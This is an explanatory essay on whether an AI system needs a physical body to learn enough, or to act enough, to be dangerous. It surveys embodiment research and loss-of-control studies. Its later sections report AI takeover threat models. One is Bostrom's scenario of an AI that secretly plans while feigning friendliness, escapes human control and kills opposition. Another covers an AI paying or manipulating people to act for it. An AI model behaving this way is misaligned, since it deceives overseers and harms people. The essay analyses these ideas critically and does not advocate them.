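# Does an AI system need a body to be dangerous?

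## Two questions: learning without a body and acting without one

Some researchers hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could one day threaten humanity as a whole. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of human control among four systemic risks that need assessment. Some people doubt these dangers because AI systems have no bodies. They argue that a chatbot is a program on a computer, so it can't hold a weapon or run away, and anyone who dislikes what it does can unplug it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of the reasons people give for not worrying about AI, calls this objection common and records it as "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us".

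The objection combines two claims. The learning claim is that an AI without bodily experience cannot become capable enough to be dangerous, because real understanding of the world comes from moving through it. The acting claim is that even a very capable AI could not do serious harm or prevent people from stopping it if it could act only through computer networks.

### Models, agents and bodies

Most of the systems in dispute are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a text, which lets them answer questions, write letters or draft computer code. On its own, a language model only turns text into text. Developers turn one into an AI agent by adding software that lets it pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or a payment account. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes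 tool use as a loop in which the model infers a next step, calls a tool, receives the result and uses it to choose the following step. An agent booking a train ticket might read a timetable, fill in a form, get an error message because the train is full, and try a later train.

A network-only AI is an agent that can act through the internet and other computer networks but has no robot body of its own. Zhu and Cai divide such a system into the model, the software around it, the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. These parts vary separately, so a strong model may have no permission to do anything, and a careless operator can give a weak one access to live accounts.

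Embodiment means having a physical body whose senses and movements connect a system to the world. A robot vacuum cleaner is embodied. When it bumps into a chair leg, a sensor registers the contact and the wheels turn the other way. Language models run on racks of computers in data centres, as *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out, but they are not embodied, because they have no confined body from which to perceive and act, moment by moment, in a lasting world that embodied creatures share. Their hardware still matters to the question of acting without a body, since people can disconnect a machine in a building.

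Some researchers define embodiment differently. In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) reserve the term for a continual renegotiation of the body's function, design and integrity, and deny that owning a body or moving it through space amounts to embodiment. They accept that, under the right conditions, a program with no means of movement might be more embodied than a walking robot. The ordinary sense of the word fits the everyday objection better, because that objection is about arms and legs.

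Virtual embodiment means controlling a simulated body, or acting from a simulated viewpoint, in a computer-generated environment. The SIMA project, which Zhu and Cai review, trains an agent to follow instructions in 3D video games. The agent receives the images on the screen and responds with keyboard and mouse actions.

Grounding is the connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. A child who has burnt a finger on a stove connects the word "hot" with a remembered pain. Much of the dispute about learning is over whether a model trained only on text has any comparable connection.

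A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. A person carrying a full cup of tea uses one when they slow down before a corner. Having a world model does not make a system an agent. Zhu and Cai give the example of Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates an environment from a text description and simulates the effects of actions in it, without being given the actor's goal.

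### The learning claim

Written out in full, the argument from learning runs as follows.

1. Some knowledge of the world comes only from sensing and moving with a body.
2. AI systems that learn from text and other recorded data have no body to sense and move with.
3. These systems therefore lack that knowledge.
4. Doing serious harm to humanity requires that knowledge.
5. These systems therefore cannot become dangerous to humanity.

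Philosophers who argue this way mostly claim that a body supplies something irreplaceable. In *The Myth of AI*, Hanna (2024) holds that digital systems cannot, even in principle, equal the "essentially embodied" mental powers of human beings, and he uses this to argue against the idea that AI is an existential threat. Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* reports a related view from Muñoz, Bernacer, Noë and Thompson, who argue that language models will never reach general intelligence because they lack a body.

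If they are right, AI systems will fall short of human intelligence in some respect. To conclude that the systems are safe, one must also show that a harmful act would require the missing knowledge, and people who make the argument often leave this step out. Hanna himself grants that computers carry out certain operations much faster than people do. A system that is worse than a person at most things can still do damage with the few it does better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that a system need not outperform humans in every cognitive domain to occupy a consequential role.

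A 2020 World Economic Forum article argues that an AI needs a physical body to ground a sense of self, which it treats as a condition for understanding other people. An AI may need a body for friendship. But the argument would count against the danger of an AI without a body only if harmful acts, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, also required a sense of self, which would have to be argued separately.

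The step is more plausible for some acts than for others. Emptying a bank account through a website doesn't require a feel for weight or balance. Growing cells in a laboratory or repairing a turbine may well depend on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice and rarely write down. Testing the learning claim therefore requires examining harmful acts one at a time and asking what knowledge each one needs, whether that knowledge comes only through a body, and whether the AI could rely on someone who has it.

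Beaulieu and Kriegman raise a more basic objection to the argument. They see no difference in principle between choosing actions in physical space and choosing them in more abstract spaces, such as language. If they are right, practice at moving a body may teach a machine little beyond how to solve problems in physical space.

### The acting claim

The argument from action has a different shape.

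1. Doing serious harm, or resisting a shutdown, takes physical action at some point.
2. A network-only AI has no body with which to act physically.
3. A network-only AI could not get enough people or machines to act for it.
4. A network-only AI therefore could not do serious harm or resist a shutdown, however capable it was.

In conversation, people usually leave out the premise about other people and machines, which is the one critics attack. *AI Risk Skepticism* answers that anything with simple internet access can affect the world through hired help, digital currencies, connected devices, infrastructure or even DNA synthesis. The Future of Life Institute, in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, writes that a superhuman intelligence with the wrong goals would need "merely an internet connection", since it could pay or manipulate people into unknowingly doing its bidding. The institute, which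 campaigns for reducing large-scale risks from AI, also mentions outsmarting financial markets, an example that challenges the idea that serious harm requires physical action by the attacker.

These replies list possible routes, but whether any of them would get an AI far if people noticed and resisted is an empirical question. Sienicki and Sienicki treat a robot body as one channel of influence alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators. The experiments on tool use that they cite demonstrate particular skills under test conditions, but in their view do not establish unrestricted autonomy or reliable operation of critical infrastructure.

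The two claims are logically independent. The Future of Life Institute's reply starts from a superhuman intelligence, which cannot arise without a body if the learning claim is true. A reader could therefore accept the whole reply and still think that no such system will ever exist. Conversely, even if researchers proved that text alone can teach a model all there is to know about the physical world, the model's owners might still be able to cut its connection, and people might refuse to work for it.

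Even if an AI needed a body to learn, that alone would not be very reassuring. The AI could learn in a robot body, and a copy of the same software could then run on an ordinary server. Engineers already build robots, so developers could supply bodies if learning required them.

The evidence on the two claims overlaps in one place. An AI that directs hired people has to know enough about the work to give usable instructions and notice when the work goes wrong. If it can get that knowledge only through a body, that also supports the claim that it needs a body to act.

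### A worker who never leaves the desk

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of the dangers of AI, argues on its website that an AI with direct use of the internet "can do anything a remote human worker or hacker could do from their computer" (on the page *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*). Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has made a fuller case for danger based on network access. The comparison with a remote worker is also useful to sceptics, because most people have a fair idea of what such a worker can and cannot do.

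Imagine a woman who works from home and never gets up from her desk, where she has a computer, a telephone and a bank account. She can write to anyone, study public records, write software, trade shares, found a company and pay its staff. She can order goods and have a courier take them to an address she has never seen. If a warehouse gives her the login for its robots, she can move boxes. But she cannot lift a box herself, smell a burning cable or see into a room that has no camera. If a pipe bursts in her company's office, she cannot stop the leak unless a plumber agrees to fix it.

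Sienicki and Sienicki separate intelligence from agency, resources and authority, and the woman's case illustrates the distinctions. She might be brilliant but have no money, or have money but no password to the system she wants to change. She might also have neither and persuade someone who has them to help. An internet connection lets her look for resources and authority but doesn't guarantee that she will find any.

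Access doesn't guarantee skill either. Zhu and Cai cite the original study of WebArena, a test on working replicas of shopping sites, discussion forums and similar services. People completed 78.24% of the tasks. On the same kinds of sites, the best agent that used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, completed 14.41%. Those figures don't measure what current agents can do, but they show that an agent can have access to a site without being able to use it well. Even an agent that can do a task may not do it reliably. If it succeeds with probability *p*, and its failures are independent of one another, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At 90% per attempt, it succeeds ten times in a row only about 35% of the time, which is a serious handicap for a long plan in which every step has to work.

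The comparison has a built-in bias because the woman at the desk was once a child who dropped cups and climbed stairs, and she draws on that experience when she explains to the plumber where the leak is. Her example assumes that whoever sits at the desk already understands the physical world as a person does, so it is evidence about the acting claim but not the learning claim.

### Four levels of threat

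An AI system could be dangerous at four levels: it could cause serious damage, be hard to switch off, take control from people, or survive without people. These levels require very different things of an AI, so a body might be unnecessary for one and nearly essential for another.

Causing serious damage depends least on having a body. A fraudster at a desk can ruin thousands of families, and the damage remains after the police take the computer away. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts loss-of-control scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm). An event can be severe but not persistent, and then being able to switch the system off helps little unless people do it in time.

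Persistence means being hard to switch off. The police can find the remote worker at one address, whereas software can run in several places at once. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a shutdown mechanism interrupts a known component but leaves open whether anybody has detected the danger, whether other copies are still running, and whether essential services can continue without the system. None of these difficulties depends on the system having a body. However, people can cut the power to a building, and a network-only AI cannot physically stop them.

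Taking control from people goes further, and official definitions of loss of control do not always make that distinction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. The definition in the European Code of Practice is humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A temporary failure could meet that definition. The one in the International AI Safety Report requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

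People can also lose control of AI systems without a struggle. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until nobody can effectively oversee them. An AI system doesn't need a body for the passive kind, because people hand over the authority themselves.

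For the active kind, Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI hard to control, including persuasion, strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. The eight do not include movement or handling objects. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability. Their evidence covers only models released up to mid-2025. The studies help assess whether an AI might try to escape control, but they don't show how far an AI with only network access would get.

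Surviving without people demands the most of an AI, and the acting claim looks strongest here. The woman at the desk would starve within weeks if nobody brought her food. An AI needs electricity, replacement chips and repairs, all of which currently depend on human labour. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, calls an AI population that could maintain itself and grow without human labour "self-sufficient AI". But an AI could take control long before it reached that point, much as human rulers have always depended on the work of the people they rule. It could also cause human extinction without being self-sufficient, and then fail for lack of maintenance. Anyone who predicts extinction still has to explain, as Sienicki and Sienicki insist, why intervention and adaptation would fail for every population, when populations live far apart and in very different circumstances.

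## Whether intelligence has to be learned through a body: the main views

The learning claim starts from the premise that some knowledge of the world comes only from sensing and moving with a body. Researchers disagree about how far that is true. Some hold that intelligence needs a physical body, some that a body in a simulated world would be enough, and some that a system needs no body, provided its symbols are grounded. Few of them were writing about danger, and most wanted to know how the human mind works or how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for an AI that can learn about as wide a range of tasks as a person can.

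### Brooks, Moravec and the argument from evolution

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for starting with bodies in two 1991 papers. At the time, many AI researchers described the world to a program in logical statements and had the program reason about them. They might tell it that a person can sit or stand on a chair, then ask how someone could reach a banana hanging from the ceiling. In *Intelligence without representation*, Brooks objected that these researchers had done the hard part themselves. They had picked out the chair in a cluttered room and decided which of its many properties mattered, which left the program only the puzzle of how to reach the banana.

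Brooks proposed building complete robots, which he called Creatures, and having them operate in real rooms from the start. He built their control systems in layers. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and another makes it head for distant places. Each layer connects sensing to movement without a central description of the room. Engineers get each layer working before they add the next. A later historical review, which shares its title with Brooks's paper *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his remark that the state of the world largely determines what a Creature does. The companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991), made situatedness and embodiment the two cornerstones of the approach. A situated robot responds to its actual surroundings instead of a description of them, and an embodied one has a body through which it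 immediately senses the results of its movements.

Brooks used evolution to connect robots that wander around an office to human thought, which is far beyond them. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that the ability to move about and survive in a changing world was the hard part to evolve, and that language and reasoning came fairly easily afterward. He concluded that mobility, keen vision and survival skills are a necessary basis for true intelligence.

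Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had argued along the same lines. Moravec's paradox, from his book *Mind Children* (1988), is that computers do well at things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things people find easy, such as grasping an object. He thought this was because natural selection has refined perception and movement for so long that people perceive and move superbly without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are slow and unreliable at it, so a machine can overtake them quickly. He also believed that human reasoning works only because it rests on older sensorimotor knowledge of how things look, feel and respond when one moves or handles them.

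The paradox doesn't support that last belief, because it concerns which skills are hard to engineer, not which skills depend on others. Chess programs, if anything, count against the belief, because they play brilliantly without ever having touched a chess piece. The time a skill took to evolve is also a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer. Natural selection had to proceed by small inherited changes, each of which had to leave the animal able to survive, and it could not draw on recorded knowledge. The order in which abilities appeared doesn't prove that the later ones need the earlier ones either, since counting came after chewing but doesn't depend on it.

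Brooks's complaint about the chair has held up better. A language model learns from ordinary text instead of a researcher's tidy list of facts, but the people who wrote that text had already decided what was worth mentioning. A recipe, for example, names the pan but not the colour of the kitchen wall. The success of language models suggests that a machine without a body may not have to work out such concepts for itself, now that people have written so much down, but it doesn't prove that the machine could have done so.

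In an early reply to Brooks, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) granted that a creature can do a startling amount without reasoning but held that it can get only so far without concepts. He argued that certain kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts or are computationally simpler with them. *Intelligence without Robots*, another early reply, accepted Brooks's demand for complete agents in real environments but denied that these agents had to be robots, a proposal that anticipated today's network-only agents. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and researchers can build and test a software agent in it at relatively low cost.

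### The symbol grounding problem

Another argument for a body concerns the meaning of words. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could have a meaning of their own, beyond what people read into them. The words in a printed book, for example, mean something only because readers understand them.

Harnad took his first illustration from the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines himself in a room, answering Chinese messages in Chinese by following rules that refer only to the shapes of the characters. His answers could convince Chinese speakers outside that he knows the language, even though he doesn't understand a word. Since a computer running the same rules does nothing that Searle isn't doing, Harnad concluded that it would not understand Chinese either.

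Harnad's own illustration is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this book alone would go from one meaningless string of characters to the next. They might still succeed, because people have deciphered ancient languages by drawing on a language they already knew and on their experience of the world. Harnad thought nobody could learn a *first* language this way, and a machine that has only symbols is in the same position as a first-language learner with only the dictionary.

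His proposed solution builds symbols up from the senses in three steps.

1. The system forms copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. By comparing these copies it can judge how alike two horses look.
2. It learns which features reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else it might confuse with them. It can then attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Harnad suggested a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, for this step.
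3. It combines names that it has already connected to things. If "horse" and "stripes" both have such a connection, then "zebra" can mean "horse" and "stripes" together.

Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "a horse with stripes" alone. In Harnad's terms, "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Only a basic set of words therefore needs a direct connection to the senses, and the rest can be learned through language.

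Harnad's paper makes a stronger case for senses than for limbs, though people often cite it as an argument for robots. He lists handling objects among the abilities that a theory of the mind must explain, and he refers to a history of interaction with things, but every step of his scheme runs on sensory input, which a fixed camera could supply. He later took a stricter view. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Harnad argued that training on pictures doesn't solve the problem for language models, because the model merely exchanges its Chinese-Chinese dictionary for a Chinese-image one, whose images are also statistical encodings and not perceptions. If that is right, a camera isn't enough, and we need to explain what turns an encoded image into a perception, since the human retina also turns light into electrical signals.

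Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied a similar argument to language models. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and, by finding patterns in the messages, eventually learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and sends the answers itself. This works for small talk. When the islander at the far end sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it turned out, the octopus can send the kind of friendly reply that has worked before, although it has no idea what a coconut is. But when a bear attacks the islander, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice, the octopus has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only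 on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because meaning connects words with something outside language.

The octopus has a body but no contact with the islands, and it would learn a good deal about coconuts from a camera on the beach. The example therefore supports the need for grounding but provides little evidence about whether the learner must move.

*To Dissect an Octopus* says the debate over this argument began with a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018, and finds that the debate has sometimes led to outright confusion. Whether the octopus could give useful answers is a separate question from whether it would understand them, though the two are easily confused. Language models have done much better than the octopus at giving useful answers, since their training text includes plenty of advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller can reply that readers supply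 the meaning of that advice, but a system that gives a criminal workable advice is dangerous whether or not it understands the words.

### Intelligence as part of a living body

Some writers think it is a mistake to treat intelligence as separate from the body. In *Post-Embodied AI*, Ben Goertzel (2004) calls the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus the most impassioned defender of this position. Dreyfus argued that human intelligence is fundamentally situated in the body. In Goertzel's summary, Dreyfus thought that considering intelligence apart from embodiment made about as little sense as considering cognition apart from memory.

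*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain as one of four fallacies in AI research. One example is an estimate, which leaves out the body, that a computer making 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second could probably perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. Yet bodies handle some tasks that people credit to brains, according to Discover's report on the paper, and researchers call this morphological computation. When a runner crosses rough ground, for example, the spring in the tendons absorbs many of the bumps before the brain can react.

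Mitchell thinks research on embodied cognition suggests that human intelligence is tightly bound up with emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense. "It's not at all clear that these attributes can be separated," she writes in a passage that Mind Matters (2021) quotes. If they can't, some well-known scenarios of dangerous AI may be impossible, because they involve a system that is brilliant at reaching its goal but has no common sense about whether the goal is worth reaching.

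Mitchell words her claim carefully, and in her lecture slides she lists how far intelligence has to be embodied as an open question. Her evidence is about humans, in whom these attributes all evolved together. Language models write working code without hunger, pain or any other bodily signal, so at least some of what people do with their intelligence can be separated from the rest.

Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, discusses the same evidence in a preprint that lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, including embodiment. The constraints are meant to be independent, so that solving one would not solve another. For embodiment, Bakshi cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who could still reason logically but made worse decisions because they had lost access to certain bodily signals. Bakshi also argues that current robots learn in the wrong order. A child handles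 cups long before learning the word "cup", but a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, gets most of its concepts from internet text and pictures and only then learns to control a machine.

Bakshi argues that a body provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot, but judges that the stronger claim, that general intelligence needs a body, "goes beyond the available evidence". That seems a fair reading of evidence like Damasio's. His patients' brains had developed to use bodily signals and then lost them, so their trouble making decisions shows how people decide, not how every possible system must. Even Bakshi's more moderate claim is only about training on language alone, and leaves open what a system might learn from pictures, simulations or software tools.

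### A simulated body

Even if a learner needs to act and observe the results, it can do so with a simulated body in a computer-generated world. When the agent turns its head, the view changes, and the agent can compare the new view with what it expected. It can also repeat actions that could damage a physical body, such as falling down stairs, many thousands of times.

Goertzel, an AI researcher who was then building a system called Novamente, turned to simulation partly because he was frustrated that work on robot minds tends to get held up by engineering the robot. He considered a body valuable but not strictly necessary, though he thought it would be foolish to try to create an AGI with no body at all, because it would learn so slowly.

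Goertzel's example is the word "apple". A person who has handled apples knows how stems tend to curve and how the bitterness of an unripe apple differs from that of other fruits. People could in principle write all this down, but most never have. The meaning of a small word such as "in" is even harder to put into words. Cyc, a large project to record common sense in formal logic, distinguished 14 senses of "in", and he thought that none of them quite captured its essential meaning. Someone who remembers thousands of examples can recognise a new case by its likeness to the old ones. Goertzel also thought that controlling a body gives practice at pursuing goals over several lengths of time, and that forming a picture of one's own body is good preparation for forming one of one's own mind.

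But Goertzel didn't think simulation alone was enough. He found the simulated worlds of 2004 too simple and wanted to supplement them with perceptual data from the real world, conversation with people and databases of ready-made facts. He called a mind with all these sources "post-embodied". He also expected a program to have trouble learning common sense from ordinary text, because it would already need common sense to understand the text. His test case was the sentence "Ben just gave Izabela the red ball", from which a program should infer that Izabela now has the ball. Language models trained on ordinary text make this inference easily, so this reason for caution is much weaker now.

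Later researchers have put more trust in virtual experience. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) gives two examples. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued in 2020 that understanding language takes experience through several senses and a body, but that the body can be virtual. Yann LeCun made an agent's world model central in a 2022 position paper, and Ma and Narayanan take him to mean that agents can build such models by interacting with simulated physics. LeCun also relies heavily on learning by observation, so he only partly advocates simulated bodies.

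The view that a simulated body is enough for intelligence faces a practical objection and a theoretical one. The practical objection is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a skill learned in simulation is used on a physical machine. An agent can learn only what its simulator contains, and no simulator reproduces everything about wet soap or a worn screw. The theoretical objection is that a simulated body seems to be just another stream of data. The program receives numbers representing an image and sends back numbers representing the angle of a joint. If that is enough for intelligence, it is hard to see why the numbers must represent a body rather than, for example, the files on a computer. A defender of virtual embodiment has to explain what is special about three-dimensional space. Goertzel has answered that people learn to think about abstract relations by first learning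 to think about spatial ones.

In The Technium's *The Need For a Body*, technology writer Kevin Kelly reports a compromise view that an AI might need a body once, to learn about cause and effect and about near and far, and could then pass that learning to other minds that have no body. Kelly is sceptical. He doubts that a human mind without a body would stay sane for long, and he expects embodied AI to be more useful as a partner to people. But the human brain has always relied on a body, whereas software need not. His point about usefulness explains why companies might want robots, but it doesn't show that a mind needs a body.

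### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan, of the University of Southern California, offer the most explicit argument that a body is unnecessary. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as the mechanism that gives symbols consistent meanings based on things outside the symbols. They examine five established definitions of intelligence, such as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and conclude that any agent with motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality, and the ability to learn from experience would satisfy all five. They then argue that an agent could have each of these four properties without a body.

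An agent with a goal has to rank some states of the world above others. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so its values must come from outside the symbols. Ma and Narayanan argue that the source doesn't have to be a living body. A share-trading program, for instance, can rank outcomes by its account balance. Several biological theories trace intelligence to the struggle to stay alive, but Ma and Narayanan regard survival as one difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment. They think a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could demand as much intelligence.

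*Prediction* is the only property that Ma and Narayanan think needs neither a body nor grounding. Language models learn to predict text from its statistical patterns. As evidence that this can achieve a great deal, they cite a 2025 study in which language models passed the Turing test, a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation.

*Causality.* To learn what causes what, an agent must be able to intervene and see what changes. The environment must have consistent rules, but it doesn't have to be physical. For example, an agent can learn about causes by deleting a file and finding that a program no longer starts. Ma and Narayanan borrow the cycle of perceiving and acting from Brooks, who treated it as the basis of intelligence, but they don't require a robot.

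To learn from experience, an agent needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad and a way to get more of the good ones. Programs without bodies have long done this by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, and some have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go.

Ma and Narayanan then describe an imaginary agent that has all four. It is a language model, running on a server, that can browse the internet, keep files as a memory and write its own tools. Its task is to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It sells fixes to computer code and small programs, compares what each activity earns, and expands the most profitable ones. A cooperative human transfers the money, verifies accounts and gets past websites that block automated visitors, but contributes no ideas. They say that such an agent, if implemented optimally, could complete tasks as complex as the human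 could.

This example shows that an agent doesn't need a body to do the task. It can't show that anyone could train such a capable agent without one, because "implemented optimally" assumes that the training has succeeded. The imaginary agent also relies on a human helper's body whenever it asks for help, so it is less independent than it seems.

The main argument also has a gap, because an agent can have each of the four properties without a body even if no single agent can have all four, at a human level, without one. A Go program learns from experience within one small set of rules, while a language model predicts text about almost anything. Combining the language model's breadth with the Go program's kind of learning may be much harder than achieving either alone. Mitchell's suspicion that the parts of intelligence come only together applies here. Recent AI agents that use software tools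 have begun to combine the properties, which favours Ma and Narayanan's view, but how far this can go has to be settled by experiment.

They also answer three objections. One is that computers are themselves embodied. They reply that the same program gives the same result on different hardware, so a computer's physical form plays no part in the computation.

Another objection is that symbols are too coarse to carry everything in the physical world. Ma and Narayanan answer with the sampling theorem, which says that a continuous signal can be reproduced exactly from samples taken at more than twice its highest frequency. People hear sounds up to about 20,000 vibrations per second, so about 40,000 samples per second capture everything they can hear, and a compact disc uses 44,100. But the theorem applies only to signals that somebody has measured. Sound is widely recorded, but hardly anyone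 records the forces on a carpenter's fingertips. Digital data could in principle carry this kind of tacit knowledge, but an AI can't learn it from records that nobody has made. Ma and Narayanan treat the limits of digital environments as a practical constraint.

The objection they take most seriously is that physical intuition, the feel for how objects fall, slip and bend, may require a body. They reply that a system can be intelligent without physical intuition, and that even this may not strictly require a body, since models have learned some physical concepts, such as gravity, from images alone. But they concede that learning it from images is extremely inefficient, and that embodied experience "may be the only tractable way". They also concede that AI will probably arise first through embodiment, because it is so hard to build a digital environment as rich and consistent as the real world.

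These concessions are large enough that an engineer who reads the whole paper could reasonably decide to build a robot. Both sides agree that learning without a body is possible in principle, so the remaining disagreement with Goertzel is about how much slower it would be. The concession about physical intuition matters most to the question of danger when a harmful act depends on handling objects.

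### How much depends on the definitions

Some advocates of embodiment define AGI as an AI that is as good as a person at everything. That includes cooking, driving and building houses, which an AI would need some kind of machine to do, so the conclusion that AGI needs a body follows almost directly from the definition. This does not settle whether a mind could learn to plan, persuade or write software without a body.

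Ma and Narayanan, by contrast, define intelligence as mastery of one's own environment, whatever that environment is. An agent whose environment consists of files and websites therefore needs no physical intuition to count as intelligent. This conclusion also follows from the definition, and they acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. They also use "embodiment" inconsistently, describing it as "both virtual and physical" in their introduction but then restricting it to presence in the physical world in their definition.

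Bakshi takes a position between the two, defining general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. An agent without a body could meet this standard if it could learn to operate a robot once somebody connected one. Under this definition, the question is therefore partly factual, and the answer depends on how much the agent could work out about movement beforehand and how quickly it would learn the rest.

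### One example of intelligence

Every creature that people recognise as intelligent has a body. Ma and Narayanan reject the inference that intelligence therefore requires one, because every such creature is also made of cells, needs food and has parents, and the same reasoning would make all of these necessary too. Bakshi treats human intelligence as a sample of one, which makes it hard to separate what intelligence requires from what people happen to have. Bakshi also admits that the case for necessity is weaker for embodiment than for symbol grounding or causal reasoning.

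The sample of natural intelligences is biased as well as small. Natural selection works on organisms that feed and reproduce, so it could not have produced a mind without a body, however easy such a mind might be to build. Before computers, people would have seen only embodied intelligence whether or not a body was necessary, so this observation doesn't favor either view. It does show that intelligence can develop through a body, which is a good reason to try that approach.

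Better evidence has to come from cases in which the body varies and other things stay roughly the same, such as people who have been unable to move or see from birth, and AI models. Goertzel mentions Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but became an articulate writer. He concluded that touch matters more than sight, and said he would rather build a robot with sensitive skin all over than one with a camera and a few bump sensors. Her case shows that a mind can do without much sensory information, but not that it can do without a body, since she had one and explored the world with her hands.

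### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about experiments that researchers can carry out.

| Experiment | If intelligence needs a physical body | If a simulated body is enough | If grounding without a body is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train models on ever more text, pictures and video | They keep failing where physical experience matters, and this holds back their reasoning in other fields | They keep failing in the same places until they practise in a simulated world | Physical intuition may lag, but reasoning improves wherever models also act and get reliable feedback |
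| Give a model long practice with a robot | It gets better at planning and causal reasoning even in subjects unrelated to bodies, and no other training does as much | Practice in a good simulation does about as much | Practice with software tools does about as much |
| Move a skill from simulation to a real machine | A serious gap remains, however good the simulator | The gap shrinks as simulators improve | Either result is possible |

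Engineers could also test Kelly's idea of scaffolding by training a model in a robot, copying it to a server and seeing whether the copy learns new subjects as well as the original. If a model needs a body only at first, the copy should do about as well. Someone who agrees with Dreyfus that intelligence is inseparable from the body would expect the copy to fall behind.

Ma and Narayanan also forecast that embodied AI will become generally intelligent before any system without a body does. If a system without a body gets there first, their forecast will be wrong, but the result will strengthen their main thesis.

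Only Bakshi attaches a numerical threshold to a prediction. Bakshi predicts that no single advance in design will bring proportional gains on both physical and abstract tasks within one generation of models. A single model release would refute this if its gains on the two kinds of test were within a factor of two of each other, with no special training for either. Bakshi suggests RLBench and Habitat for the physical side and MATH and LogiQA for the abstract side. Both physical tests take place in simulation, so they can't show whether a real body adds anything. If the prediction comes true because reasoning improves faster than physical skill, that won't count against Ma and Narayanan, who expect reasoning to advance without a body. A more informative experiment would give two copies of a model equal amounts of practice, one with a robot and one with software tools, and then test both on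 subjects unrelated to bodies, such as contract law. If the copy that used the robot did clearly and repeatedly better, Ma and Narayanan would find the result hard to explain.

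## The case that network access is enough to be dangerous

The acting claim is that an AI could not do serious harm through computer networks alone, even if it had already learned everything it needed to know, with or without a body. Writers who reject this claim make two main arguments. Some argue that a system far more intelligent than people would find a way around its lack of a body. Others argue that AIs no more intelligent than people would be dangerous if there were hundreds of millions of them.

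### The argument from superior intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one of its chapters, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that he thought might be particularly important to an AI seeking control of the world. They are improving its own intelligence, planning against opposition, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. None of them is a physical skill, although developing technology usually requires experiments. The AI wouldn't need all six at the start. If it was very good at AI research, for example, it might use that to give itself social skills.

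Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that can outwit any single security expert doesn't qualify unless it can also outdo all the world's experts working together with all their tools. A system that could plan, persuade and invent better than everyone else combined would be dangerous almost by definition, so the argument is hard to dispute, but it covers fewer systems than it seems to. A sceptic does better to ask whether anyone could build such a system. The defenders' tools also include other AIs, so the standard gets harder to meet as those AIs improve.

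In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that helps improve itself and eventually does most of that work. It then makes a long-term plan in secret while pretending to be friendly, and escapes human control if it needs to. It acts openly only at the end, perhaps by killing people to remove opposition. The AI would not need a body until that last stage, when somebody or something has to build and use the weapons it has designed.

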